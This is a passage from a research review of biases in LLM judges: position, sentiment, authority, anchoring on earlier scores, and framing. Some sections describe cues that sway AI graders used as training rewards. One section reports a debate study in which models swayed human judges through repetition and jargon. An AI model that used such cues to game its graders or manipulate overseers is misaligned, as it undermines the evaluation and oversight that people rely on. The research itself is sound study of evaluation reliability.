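The subtraction can also hide a bias. If a judge picks A half the time on some pair, and a cue raises this to 90%, two plain runs agree half the time, and so do a plain run and a run with the cue (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1). The excess is therefore zero, however strong the cue's influence. Some judges are this erratic. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that two judges never changed their verdict on many questions, while on one reasoning question GPT-4.1-mini had a flip rate of 56%. In *Bias in the Loop* (2026), a code model judging software tests agreed with itself on only 50.4% of repeats. Cues also change verdicts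 most often on close calls. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* tested models that return a probability for each answer instead of text. On most tests, these models changed 30% of the verdicts they had given with a probability below 0.6, and only 3% of those above 0.9.

Very steady judges have the opposite problem, since any edit may change some of their verdicts. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) describes judges, including Gemma and Llama, set to give the same reply to the same prompt every time. Adding typos changed 1.2% of Gemma's verdicts and 10.7% of Llama's. By CALM's arithmetic, Llama would have an excess of nearly 11 points, even though typos are hardly a cue. A better control is a second edit that carries no cue. The October 2026 rerun included one, a note that an assistant was a software engineer. Among the probability models, it changed about as many verdicts as the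 notes about minority identities did, so the identities probably had little effect there.

A high consistency rate doesn't show that a judge is fair. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) points out that a judge is perfectly consistent if it always picks the first answer.

### Emotional tone, and where the cue sits

Sentiment had the largest excess for both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the pooled figures obscure how much the effect depended on which answer was angry. GPT-4o kept 99% of its verdicts when the worse answer was made to sound angry, and 24% when the better one was. Anger counted against the answer in both cases, but the worse answer had already lost, so marking it down further didn't change the verdict.

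This matters for the rest of CALM because its padding and claimed majorities favor the worse answer, as do the citations in its examples. A judge that penalizes padding will pass CALM's verbosity test, and may even look more accurate with the padding than without it. The 2026 rerun therefore added some of these cues to the better answer too. It also found that 2026 judges hardly react to position any more, but react to emotional tone at least as strongly as judges did in 2024.

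### What CALM gave up by leaving people out

Ye and colleagues objected that human raters are expensive and that their subjective judgments make it hard to establish a correct answer or to reproduce a result. The second objection is a good one when people supply the answer key. But the robustness rate compares a judge only with itself, and people could have taken the same test, with one group grading the original pairs and another grading the pairs with the cue. Disagreements among the raters would then have been part of the result.

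In CALM, five students of language technology checked the cues but did not grade the answers. They found that at least 98% of the rewrites carried the intended bias and that 90 to 97% introduced no other bias.

The paper's own example of sentiment bias shows why that would have helped. The question is whether "laughter" would appear on a dictionary page with the guide words "lever" and "litter". Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred a plain explanation to a chatty one, until GPT-4-Turbo rewrote the plain one to include "not rocket science!" and "Get it right!" The judge then switched, because the confrontational tone might put users off. Its instructions asked it to consider helpfulness, and plenty of human graders would surely mark down an answer that scolds the reader. (Both versions also claim that "laughter" comes after "litter" in the alphabet. The judge missed this each time.)

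Ye and colleagues suggest that models may have inherited sentiment bias from people. CALM can't test that, because a changed verdict shows that the judge is sensitive to the cue, but not whether people would have changed their verdicts too. It also can't always show that the change was a mistake. In the 2026 rerun, some emotional rewrites changed almost every LLM judge's verdict, and others changed almost none. The pairs where almost every verdict changed may be hard for any model, or the rewrites may have damaged more than the tone. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* concludes that only human judgments of the same items could distinguish these explanations.

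### JudgeBiasBench

JudgeBiasBench, from March 2026, tries to separate bias from error. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) define bias as a shift in judgment caused by something irrelevant to the answer's quality. A judge that misses a false statement has misjudged quality, so they count this as an error and leave out CALM's fallacy oversight.

Their taxonomy has four categories: superficial quality (features of the answer's style), context (material around the answers), presentation (layout), and diversity (identity). For each of twelve biases, they drew 500 answer pairs from a collection with human preference labels. In the seven style tests, Gemini 2.0 Flash removed the feature from the better answer and added it to the worse one. In the gender and race tests, the better answer began with a phrase such as "I am a woman."

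The suite also tests two kinds of judge. A generative judge writes out its verdict, often after some reasoning. A discriminative judge outputs only a numerical score for each answer, which developers mostly use as a reward in training. Because it scores each answer separately, three of the tests do not apply to it.

The measure is the bias sensitivity rate (BSR), the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong with the cue:

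BSR = (verdicts correct before and wrong after) / (verdicts correct before).

All figures in the table are percentages. Selene Mini is a generative judge fine-tuned for grading, and the last two columns show discriminative judges.

| Category | Bias | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Selene Mini | Skywork V2 (Llama) | Tulu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superficial quality | Length | 66.0 | 11.2 | 23.9 | 15.5 | 30.8 |
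| | Authority | 28.2 | 3.1 | 21.6 | 3.6 | 9.8 |
| | Beauty (attractive formatting) | 41.1 | 22.1 | 47.9 | 20.4 | 40.4 |
| | Assertiveness | 35.3 | 5.9 | 43.8 | 6.3 | 18.6 |
| | Sycophancy (agreeing with the user) | 39.7 | 8.1 | 30.0 | 13.7 | 20.5 |
| | Sentiment | 22.3 | 5.5 | 20.6 | 4.7 | 12.4 |
| | Concreteness (figures, technical terms) | 45.5 | 1.7 | 25.9 | 7.9 | 14.8 |
| Context | Bandwagon | 43.6 | 19.5 | 18.6 | – | – |
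| | Superficial reflection | 13.5 | 11.9 | 15.6 | – | – |
| Presentation | Position | 52.8 | 9.6 | 15.1 | – | – |
| Diversity | Gender | 16.3 | 10.3 | 17.4 | 15.2 | 33.5 |
| | Race | 21.7 | 12.7 | 19.5 | 21.1 | 55.0 |
| All | | 35.2 | 10.2 | 23.9 | 11.4 | 25.0 |

Across all 18 judges, the overall rate ranged from 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 42.4% for Prometheus 7B, another fine-tuned judge. Zhou and colleagues conclude that general-purpose models resist bias better than specialised ones. Size may explain much of this difference, since the specialised generative judges are all small. Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model of similar size, scored 26.9%, worse than Selene Mini. Accuracy without a cue predicted robustness poorly. Two discriminative judges both got about 83% of the original pairs right, but one had twice the other's BSR.

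BSR counts noise as bias because it doesn't subtract the verdicts that would change if the judge were rerun without cues. The paper's counts of changed verdicts help separate the two, since noise changes verdicts in both directions. When the cues were added, GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 1,087 verdicts from correct to wrong and 118 from wrong to correct, which lowered its accuracy by 22 percentage points. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the counts were 384 and 291, and accuracy fell by 2 points, so most of the changes behind its 10.2% BSR were offset by changes in the opposite direction.

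That net figure could make judges look less biased than they are, because of how Zhou and colleagues checked the rewrites. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade each rewritten pair again and dropped the pair if Gemini no longer picked the answer that people had preferred. This removes pairs in which the rewrite really did improve the worse answer, but it also removes pairs in which the cue biased Gemini's verdict, which are the ones most likely to bias other judges.

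Two doctoral students checked 100 of the surviving pairs and agreed that the better answer was still better in 97. Their instructions were to ignore the added feature, so their answers can't show whether it would have swayed them.

The gender and race tests also lack a neutral opening, such as "I am a software engineer", for comparison. A chatbot's answer that begins "I am black" is odd, and that oddness, rather than racial bias, could change a judge's verdict. However, the gap between 33.5% and 55.0% for Tulu 3 suggests that the particular identity matters to some judges.

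### Training judges to ignore the cues

Zhou and colleagues then tried to train the biases away. GPT-4o wrote extra bad answers to the training questions, each with a subtle mistake and a heavy dose of one cue. The generative judge first imitated GPT-4o's written reasoning on 100 examples per bias. It then went through reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and a deduction of 0.5 for a reply in the wrong format. The discriminative judge learned to score the good answer above all the bad ones together, by minimising

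L = −log [ e^(s⁺/τ) / (e^(s⁺/τ) + e^(s⁻/τ) + Σ e^(s̃ᵢ/τ)) ],

where s⁺ is the score of the good answer, s⁻ that of the ordinary bad one, s̃ᵢ those of the bad answers with cues, and τ a constant that sets how sharply the scores compete. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B, in per cent.

| Judge | Training | Accuracy without cue | Accuracy with cue | BSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative | None | 71.8 | 61.4 | 26.9 |
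| Generative | Same method, no cue examples | 73.1 | 64.9 | 20.7 |
| Generative | Bias-aware | 72.1 | 77.4 | 10.8 |
| Discriminative | Same method, no cue examples | 74.3 | 58.4 | 30.4 |
| Discriminative | Bias-aware | 75.5 | 80.5 | 12.2 |

The drop in BSR is large, but the trained judges were about 5 points more accurate with the cue than without it, whereas a judge that ignored cues would do equally well either way. In training, the style cues always came with a bad answer, so the judges may have learned to treat confident wording or a citation as a sign of a bad answer. Judges that learned this would score well on the benchmark, because it also adds its style cues to the worse answer. Adding them to the better answer would show whether this had happened. The gender and race tests do add their cues to the better answer, but Zhou and colleagues report only combined scores for the trained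 judges. *BiasReducer* (2026) tests its own training method on the seven style tests, so its results have the same problem.

Bias-aware training had mixed effects on general grading. It lowered the scores of each kind of judge by about 4 points on JudgeBench, a test of hard comparisons, but raised the discriminative judge's scores by 3 to 4 points on two other benchmarks. Reducing one bias may also increase another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that a penalty on length can push a model towards flattery and displays of confidence instead. Instead of training the judge, Yin and colleagues either warn it about the bias or have it criticise and revise its own verdict.

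### Which of these biases have a human counterpart

Model biases named after human ones may not follow the human pattern. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) reports that, of the biases it tested in seven models, only anchoring behaved as it does in humans, while the others tended to go in the opposite direction.

The table below sorts the two suites' biases by how well the comparison with human raters holds. "Established" means that people show a similar bias when they rate, though not necessarily an equally strong one. The placement of authority and formatting is based on an experiment cited in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, in which fake references and rich formatting swayed human judges as well as models.

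| Bias | Human counterpart | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwagon | Established | CoBBLEr's crowd workers leaned towards a claimed majority in the same task |
| Position | Established, but weak | The same workers' choices often changed with the order, with almost no net preference for either place |
| Authority, beauty | Established | Both cues swayed human judges, though "beauty" here means formatting and not a person's looks |
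| Length, verbosity | Established | People can favour longer answers too, but less than LLM judges do |
| Assertiveness, concreteness | Established outside grading | People tend to trust confident speakers and detailed accounts, but neither suite tried its items on people |
| Self-enhancement | Established | People also overrate their own work |
| Compassion fade | Loose | Nobody in the test needs help |
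| Sentiment | Loose | The affect heuristic, which CALM invokes, concerns the rater's own feelings, while the test changes the tone of the answer |
| Distraction | Loose | The irrelevant line is about the assistant, and takes no attention away from a demanding task |
| Diversity, gender, race | Loose | Human raters discriminate against people, and these tests give an identity to a chatbot |
| Sycophancy | Loose | A sycophant flatters to gain favour, while this judge rewards an answer for flattering somebody else |
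| Fallacy oversight | None as a bias | People miss bad reasoning too, but no irrelevant cue causes the mistake |
| Chain of thought | None | The test changes the judge's method, and mostly improves its accuracy |
| Refinement awareness | None established | A teacher may see earlier drafts, but the test also gives the judge more text to read, and has no human data |
| Superficial reflection | None | It depends on reading two answers as one train of thought |

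Superficial reflection is the clearest case of a bias that seems specific to models. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) noticed that DeepSeek's reasoning models tended to prefer the later of two answers. The preference grew when they inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the answers. They attribute this to training texts in which long reasoning leads up to a final answer, so the second answer looks like a correction of the first. A person who knows that two different systems wrote the answers has no reason to read them that way.

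The explanation is plausible but incomplete. DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model, showed a similar pattern, which Wang and colleagues attributed to shared training data. On JudgeBiasBench, the same phrase overturned 11.4% of the correct verdicts of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and 33.7% of those of Qwen2.5-7B, a non-reasoning model.

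## Anchoring on an earlier score

Neither CALM nor JudgeBiasBench tests for anchoring, in which a number that someone has just seen pulls their own estimate towards it. CALM's refinement-awareness test comes closest, but it shows the judge an earlier draft without the draft's score. Judges can easily see earlier scores in the common set-up where a model revises its text until a judge's score is high enough, because the score from one round can stay in the prompt for the next.

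### How far a random number moves people

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, asked people to estimate percentages, such as the share of United Nations members that are African countries. They spun a wheel numbered from 0 to 100 in front of the participants, who said whether the true figure was higher or lower than the number it showed and then gave an estimate. The median estimate was 25% in the group that saw 10 and 45% in the group that saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

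Their explanation, anchoring and adjustment, is that people start from the number and move away from it, but stop too soon. It also covers starting numbers that people produce themselves. High-school students with five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median answer of 2,250, while those who saw the same product written from 1 up to 8 gave a median answer of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Presumably both groups multiplied the first few numbers and guessed upwards from there.

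Chapman and Johnson (1999), in *Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values*, suggest that an anchor makes people think of the features of an item that fit the number. On this account, a grader who has seen a low mark for an essay will notice more of its faults.

Effort and expertise don't protect people very well from anchoring. According to the chapter *Anchoring effect*, people who deliberately resist an anchor still tend to move towards it. *The Effect of Depth of Processing and Delay on the Anchoring Effect* describes a 2006 experiment in which sentencing demands set by a throw of dice swayed legal professionals. *What have I just done?* cites a 2008 study of a task closer to grading, in which anchors changed people's judgments of how well others had performed.

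A simple formula helps to compare the strength of anchoring in different experiments. If a rater would give the verdict q without an anchor, and then sees the anchor a, the new verdict is

s = (1 − w)q + wa,

where w is 0 for a rater who ignores the anchor and 1 for one who copies it. In the wheel experiment, the anchors were 55 points apart and the median estimates 20 points apart, so w was about 20/55, or 0.36.

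### Examiners who could see the first mark

This effect matters to examination boards because they sometimes pay a second examiner to check the first. In *Removing the marks from examination scripts before remarking them*, Murphy (1979) compared the marks that two senior examiners gave to 200 scripts, half of which still carried the original marks and comments. Removing these considerably changed how closely the examiners agreed with the original marks and with each other.

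Vidal Rodeiro (2007), in *Agreement between outcomes from different double marking models*, used a similar design with 200 scripts in Classical Greek and 200 in English, from exams that pupils in England usually take at 16. In each subject, two experienced examiners each marked half of the scripts blind and the other half with the original marks and comments visible, so every script received one mark of each kind. The Greek paper was out of 60 and the English paper out of 40.

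| | Greek, blind | Greek, first mark visible | English, blind | English, first mark visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same mark as the first examiner | 17% | 50% | 3% | 36% |
| Average gap from the first mark | 1.97 | 0.67 | 5.64 | 1.84 |

Seeing the first mark reduced the average gap by about two thirds in both subjects. In the formula, w was roughly 0.67, nearly twice its value in the wheel experiment.

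The examiners were not necessarily making a mistake. Vidal Rodeiro notes that they may have been unable to ignore the earlier mark, or may have seen why the first examiner gave it and agreed. Two assistant examiners also marked all the scripts blind, providing a third set of marks for comparison. In English, their marks correlated 0.70 with the original marks, 0.68 with the experienced examiners' blind marks, and 0.74 with the marks those examiners gave after seeing the original. The pattern was the same in Greek, but the differences were tiny.

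So the earlier mark seems to have made the second one slightly more accurate, as you would expect from combining two noisy marks. Averaging the original mark and the experienced examiner's blind mark, with both on the same scale, would have raised the correlation in English to about 0.75.

The second mark is a poor check on the first if the second examiner has seen the first mark. For English scripts, a principal examiner had to settle any case where the two marks differed by more than 4 points. The marks differed by that much on 52% of the scripts that experienced examiners marked blind, but on only 12% of those where they could see the first mark. If the first examiner had made a bad mistake, the second examiner's mark would probably have moved most of the way towards the wrong mark.

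Some of this influence may have come from the comments rather than the marks. *Examiners' annotations* cites a suggestion that earlier comments sway examiners where the mark scheme leaves them uncertain. The effect, measured in marks, was larger in English, where the questions left more to the examiner's judgment. Totals alone also seem to matter. *The effect of manipulating features of examinees' scripts on their perceived quality* reports that judges setting grade boundaries are less likely to prefer a lower-scoring script to a higher-scoring one when they know the totals.

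### An earlier score in the judge's prompt

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, August 2026) reports the most direct test on LLM judges. The researchers used 20 texts by GPT-5.2, five each for summarization, code review, creative writing and factual questions. They asked the model for "competent but not exceptional" work and replaced any text that was uniformly excellent or poor. Eight LLM judges scored the texts from 0 to 5, and a score of 4.0 or more counted as acceptance. No human raters scored the texts.

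Each judge saw each text under three conditions:

- the task, the text and the grading criteria alone
- the same with a notice that the text was a revision
- the same with the notice, an attempt number from 1 to 4, and a "prior score" drawn at random from 0 to 3.99

The text never changed. Kapetanovic and colleagues kept the prior score below 4.0 because the revision loop they were imitating does not send accepted texts back to the judge. They ran each combination of judge, text and condition 100 times at each of four temperatures, making 192,000 calls and getting 185,271 valid scores. The scores cover only 20 texts, and the confidence intervals rightly reflect the number of texts rather than the number of calls.

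The table compares the third condition with the first.

| Judge | Change in mean score (95% interval) | Change in acceptance rate, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | −0.706 (−1.139 to −0.245) | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 (−0.457 to −0.361) | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 (−0.326 to −0.221) | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 (−0.298 to −0.208) | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 (−0.324 to −0.150) | −8.9 |
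| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 (−0.130 to −0.001) | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 (−0.050 to −0.001) | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 (−0.054 to +0.038) | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores, though two of the seven lowered them only slightly. Llama-3.1-8B's change is indistinguishable from zero, as are the changes in acceptance rate for the two largest Llama models. A small shift in the average can matter when many scores lie near 4.0, as Gemma's results show. Size doesn't explain which judges are resistant, since the smallest Llama model shifted far more than the other two. All eight models are more than a year old, so current judges may react differently.

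The effect also varied with the kind of text. Averaged over the judges, scores fell by 0.34 for factual questions, 0.32 for summaries and 0.28 for creative writing, but by only 0.05 for code review. Ease of checking does not seem to explain the small drop for code review, since factual questions should be at least as easy to check and had the largest drop. Each category had only five texts, so the difference could come from those particular texts rather than from the category.

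Scores close to 5 have more room to fall than to rise, which could produce a downward shift by itself. Kapetanovic and colleagues therefore looked separately at the 60 judge-text pairs whose average score in the first condition was between 3.0 and 4.5. Scores fell in 50 of these pairs, and the average change across all 60 was a drop of 0.23, so the upper limit of the scale can't fully explain the shift.

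### Whether the judge follows the number

If judges anchor as people do, a prior score of 1.0 should lower the verdict more than a prior score of 3.9. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 on one piece of creative writing, using prior scores of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9. The average verdict was 5.00 with no metadata, 4.80 with the revision notice, and 4.36 with a prior score.

They also looked at the probability that GPT-4.1 assigned to each possible first digit of its score. Without metadata, it gave "5" a probability of 93%. With any of the four prior scores, it gave "4" a probability of nearly 100%. They call this response threshold-like because adding the metadata changes the verdict, but the size of the prior score has little further effect. In the wheel experiment, by contrast, people's estimates depended heavily on whether they saw 10 or 65.

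However, the first digits can't distinguish a threshold from ordinary anchoring. An average of 4.36 means that the verdicts had decimals, and these could have followed the prior score while the first digit stayed the same. If GPT-4.1 anchored in the ordinary way, with w = 0.25, the formula would give a verdict of 4.0 after a prior score of 1.0 and about 4.7 after a prior score of 3.9. The first digit would be 4 every time, and the average over all four prior scores would be 4.37, almost exactly the average GPT-4.1 gave.

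Another experiment in the same paper suggests ordinary anchoring. When GPT-4.1 scored a summary about relativity, the score it gave rose by 0.27 for each additional point in the prior score, or by nearly 0.8 points between prior scores of 1.0 and 3.9. This puts w at about 0.27, somewhat lower than in the wheel experiment.

Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested three Llama models. The smallest gave lower verdicts that hardly depended on the number, which fits the threshold account. The two larger ones barely reacted to the metadata, so their results are not evidence for or against it. The threshold may exist for some combinations of judge and text, but it does not look like a general difference between models and people.

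### Reasoning and warnings

Kapetanovic and colleagues used the summary about relativity to test two remedies on GPT-4.1. The first was an instruction to assess each criterion step by step before scoring, and the second was a warning to disregard any prior scores, attempt numbers and revision metadata.

| Instruction | No metadata | With prior score | Total effect | Change per point of prior score |
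|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 4.245 | 3.817 | −0.429 | +0.27 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 4.458 | 3.825 | −0.633 | +0.51 |
| Warning | 4.500 | 4.043 | −0.457 | −0.01 |

Neither instruction reduced the total effect. Reasoning increased it by 48%, but only by raising the scores given without metadata. Scores given when a prior score was present stayed almost the same.

After the warning, GPT-4.1's verdicts no longer followed the number, but they were still almost half a point lower with the metadata than without it. The warning may have removed the part of the effect that resembles human anchoring and left a general penalty for texts that had failed before. If so, the number affected GPT-4.1 less than an anchor usually affects people. This result comes from one model and one text, though. Kapetanovic and colleagues cite earlier tests by Lou and Sun in which neither reasoning nor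 an instruction to ignore the anchor fully removed its effect on GPT-4's and Gemini's numerical estimates.

### Wrong labels on real messages

Kapetanovic and colleagues work at Infobip, a messaging company with a system that checks whether campaigns follow the rules. They took 441 cases that people had labelled as compliant, drifting or prohibited. An older model had labelled 219 of these correctly and 222 wrongly. GPT-4.1 then judged all 441 again.

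Of 222 cases with a wrong label, GPT-4.1 corrected 48 when given no metadata, 51 when given only a revision notice, and 25 when given both the notice and the wrong label. Adding both thus reduced corrections by 48%, while the notice alone did not reduce them.

For the other 219 cases, Kapetanovic and colleagues replaced the correct label with a wrong one. GPT-4.1's correct verdicts fell from 167 to 150, and it switched to the wrong label in 17 of the original 167 cases (10.18%). The warning worked better here than on the summary, and with it GPT-4.1 got 163 cases right whether or not it saw the wrong label. With step-by-step reasoning, the wrong label still lowered its accuracy by about 5 percentage points.

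These figures overstate the harm of earlier labels in ordinary use, because every label GPT-4.1 saw was wrong. In practice, the 219 cases would have had correct labels. GPT-4.1 on its own got 215 of the 441 cases right, about as many as the older model, so the older model's labels deserved some weight.

Without metadata, GPT-4.1 disagreed with the older model on 76 of the 222 wrongly labelled cases. Seeing the labels reduced this to 41, a drop of 46%. As a rough estimate, if seeing correct labels had fixed the same share of its 52 errors in the other group, GPT-4.1 would have gained about 24 correct verdicts there, against the 23 it lost in the first group, and its accuracy would have stayed about the same. As with the examiners, the main loss would be an independent second opinion.

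### How close this is to human anchoring

The wheel was visibly random, whereas the prompt presented the prior score as a genuine evaluation, so the fairer human comparison is an examiner who sees a colleague's mark. The prior score influenced GPT-4.1 relatively little by comparison, with w at about 0.27 for the summary and about 0.67 for Vidal Rodeiro's examiners.

The comparison is still unequal. The examiners saw comments as well as marks, and the marks reflected the quality of the script they were grading. The judges learned the score of an earlier draft that someone had supposedly revised since. A low score for an old draft is weaker evidence about the new one, so a careful human grader might discount it more than Vidal Rodeiro's examiners discounted the original marks.

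It is also unclear how much of the judges' shift came from the prior score, because the third condition added an attempt number and changed the metadata layout as well. Kapetanovic and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a test would need the same layout with an irrelevant number in it.

All the prior scores were also below the acceptance threshold, while most of the texts were good enough to score higher. A judge that marked down any rejected text would therefore show the same fall as one that anchored. Prior scores of 5.0 would help distinguish these explanations, because anchoring should then raise the verdict on a mediocre text. The best experiment would show both high and low prior scores to human graders as well as model judges, with the same 20 texts and metadata.

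A score given to one answer can also influence how a judge scores another. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a judge of financial advice whose scores for unrelated answers shifted after its developers added one example of an answer worth 4 points. This may be anchoring, but an example also gives the judge information about how to use the scale.

Earlier scores can be useful. In *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins* (Han, Devkota and colleagues, 2026), models predicted the ratings that 301 young smokers gave, on a five-point scale, to messages about quitting. Without a person's earlier ratings, the models were right at most 39% of the time. With seven of those ratings and a profile of the person, the best models were right 45 to 49% of the time. Kapetanovic and colleagues cite this paper for the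 claim that earlier scores can help human raters, but no human rater in the study saw an earlier score. The examination studies are better evidence for that claim.

### Anchoring in an argument

Some researchers use "anchoring" for the influence of an early argument rather than a number. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested this effect on people in October 2026, in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. Two language models debated which of two suspects had committed the crime in a detective story, and each of 369 participants read one debate and picked the culprit. In some debates, one side kept returning to a single reason from its opening argument, such as a flaw in the suspect's alibi, and asked whether the other side's evidence outweighed it.

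This tactic moved the participants' choices towards that side by an estimated 9.2 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from −2.4 to 20.4, so the tactic may have had no effect. Only 16 of the 68 debates used it, with about five participants planned for each. When Liu and colleagues pooled it with three other tactics, including jargon and longer arguments, the average shift was a statistically significant 8.6 points.

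The link to the wheel experiment is loose. Someone who gives more weight to a reason because a speaker keeps repeating it may be responding to emphasis rather than adjusting a starting estimate. The experiment by Liu and colleagues also can't show whether people are more or less susceptible than models. Before recruiting participants, they had six language models judge every debate, and kept a manipulated version only if it moved at least one model towards the manipulated side and none away from it. This filter guaranteed some susceptibility among the models, and arguments that had not passed it might have moved people less.

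## Framing, or the same question in different words

In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. The first would save 200 people for certain. The second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people (72%) chose the certain option. Another group read about the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option. This is a framing effect, in which people decide differently when logically equivalent options are described differently.

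In grading, the frame is usually the instruction. "Is this answer correct?" and "Is this answer wrong?" require the same judgment, so a consistent judge says yes to one and no to the other. A judge that picks A as the better of two answers should also pick B as the worse. These questions only loosely resemble the disease problem, because they involve no gamble and no gains or losses. Rewording the question also gives the judge no new information, unlike adding a revision notice or an author label.

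*More or Less Wrong* (2025) distinguishes framing effects, which push answers in a particular direction, from general prompt sensitivity, where answers change with the wording but not in a consistent direction. Experiments on judges have found both.

### Asking whether an answer is wrong

The most direct test of framing in judges is by Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*. They had 14 LLM judges check 1,000 answers for truthfulness, 1,000 texts for toxicity, 1,000 sentences for grammar, and 300 chatbot replies for usable guidance towards a prohibited goal. Each judge assessed every item twice, once with a positive question ("is the ANSWER truthful?") and once with its negation ("is the ANSWER not truthful?"), reasoning step by step before replying yes or no. Two yeses or two noes counted as a contradiction.

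The table shows the percentage of items on which seven of the judges contradicted themselves.

| Judge | Truthfulness | Harmful guidance | Toxicity | Grammar | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 6.1 | 6.7 | 3.2 | 6.8 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5 | 5.6 | 10.7 | 2.1 | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 9.3 | 11.0 | 4.8 | 2.9 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o | 8.5 | 10.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 7.4 | 7.9 |
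| Qwen 2.5 14B | 17.8 | 12.7 | 70.9 | 4.3 | 26.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 59.4 | 80.1 | 34.2 | 91.6 | 66.3 |

A judge that guessed at random would contradict itself on half the items. Llama 3.2 1B did so on 91.6% of the grammar items, so it mostly gave the same reply whether or not the question was negated. Larger models generally did much better, but Qwen 2.5 14B contradicted itself on 70.9% of the toxicity items, compared with 5.7% for the 7B version.

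Noise explains little of this for GPT-5-mini, the only judge with a control. When Hwang and colleagues ran the model three times on identical prompts, its verdicts disagreed on 0.8% of items.

The models also differed in whether they favored yes or no. Hwang and colleagues report how far each judge's overall share of yes answers was from 50%. Combined with the contradiction rates, these figures imply that GPT-5 gave two noes about four times as often as two yeses, while Llama 3.3 70B did roughly the reverse.

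Some of the contradictions may not be errors. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) points out that different answers to two paraphrases don't show an error if a reader could fairly understand the paraphrases differently. This applies to the harmful guidance questions, which ask whether a reply "provided" or "avoided" concrete guidance, because some replies do a little of each. One reply about stealing from a charity suggested setting up a fake charity and soliciting donations on social media. GPT-5 said that this did not provide concrete guidance, because it was vague, and did not avoid it either, because it named a tactic. A human rater might well say the same. The grammar questions leave less room for an in-between answer, and GPT-5 still contradicted itself on 4.7% of those sentences. No people took the test, so it is unclear how often a careful person would make mistakes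 on the negated questions.

### Asking which answer is worse

In pairwise comparison, a judge can be more accurate when asked which answer is worse instead of which is better. Song, Zheng and Luo (2025), in *GRP*, made this change in the instructions to three judges from 2024 and tested them on 350 pairs of answers by GPT-4o. They counted a verdict as correct only if the judge was right with the answers in both orders.

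| Judge | "Which is better?" | "Which is worse?" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.7% correct | 66.2% correct |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.0% | 66.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 57.1% | 59.4% |

Song and colleagues suggest that finding a flaw in one answer may be easier than showing that the other is better, or that models are too ready to endorse an answer. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Some of the gain may also come from verdicts that depended less on the order of the answers. On 270 pairs written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the three gains shrank to less than 2 points, so the benefit may not be reliable.

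The flip rate can't be calculated from these accuracy figures. If the reversed question corrected 30 verdicts and made 14 correct ones wrong, the number of correct verdicts would rise by 16, although 44 had changed.

### Rewording without reversing

Rewording a question can change a judge's verdict even when the question's direction stays the same. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested 25 judges with pairs of instructions such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" They showed each judge every item twice under each instruction so that they could subtract the judge's own noise, as CALM's consistency rate also allows.

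| Task | Verdicts changed by rewording, beyond the judge's own noise (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 18.1 |
| Checking a statement's accuracy | 5.7 |
| Choosing the better of two responses | 4.5 |
| Choosing the more relevant of two passages | 3.4 |

Much of the difference between coherence and the other tasks comes from the five-point scale, where a small shift can change the score. When Bellibatlu and colleagues grouped scores of 4 and 5 as "high" and the rest as "low", the figure for coherence fell to 7.4 points. They excluded results where a judge agreed with itself on less than 90% of repeats, because these were too noisy for the subtraction.

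Results for Llama 3.3 70B allow a rough comparison between rewording and negation. The model changed 4.8% of its verdicts on factual accuracy when *JudgeSense* reworded the question, and contradicted itself on 15.5% of truthfulness items when Hwang and colleagues negated the question. Both tests took their items from TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that people often get wrong. The prompts differed in other ways too, but negation seems to make this model considerably less consistent than rewording does.

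Verdicts change more easily with wording when the pair is close in quality. *The Coin Flip Judge?* chose such pairs and ran each of two judges 20 times under each of two equivalent instructions. Averaging over runs removes much of the noise, but the majority verdict still differed between the instructions in 25% of cases, a figure based on only ten questions.

### A preferred word, place or verdict

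When a judge answers "no" to both "Is this correct?" and "Is this wrong?", it may be favoring the word "no", favoring the option printed last, or rejecting whatever claim the question contains. Hwang and colleagues always asked for "Yes or No" in that order, so their results cannot distinguish these three explanations.

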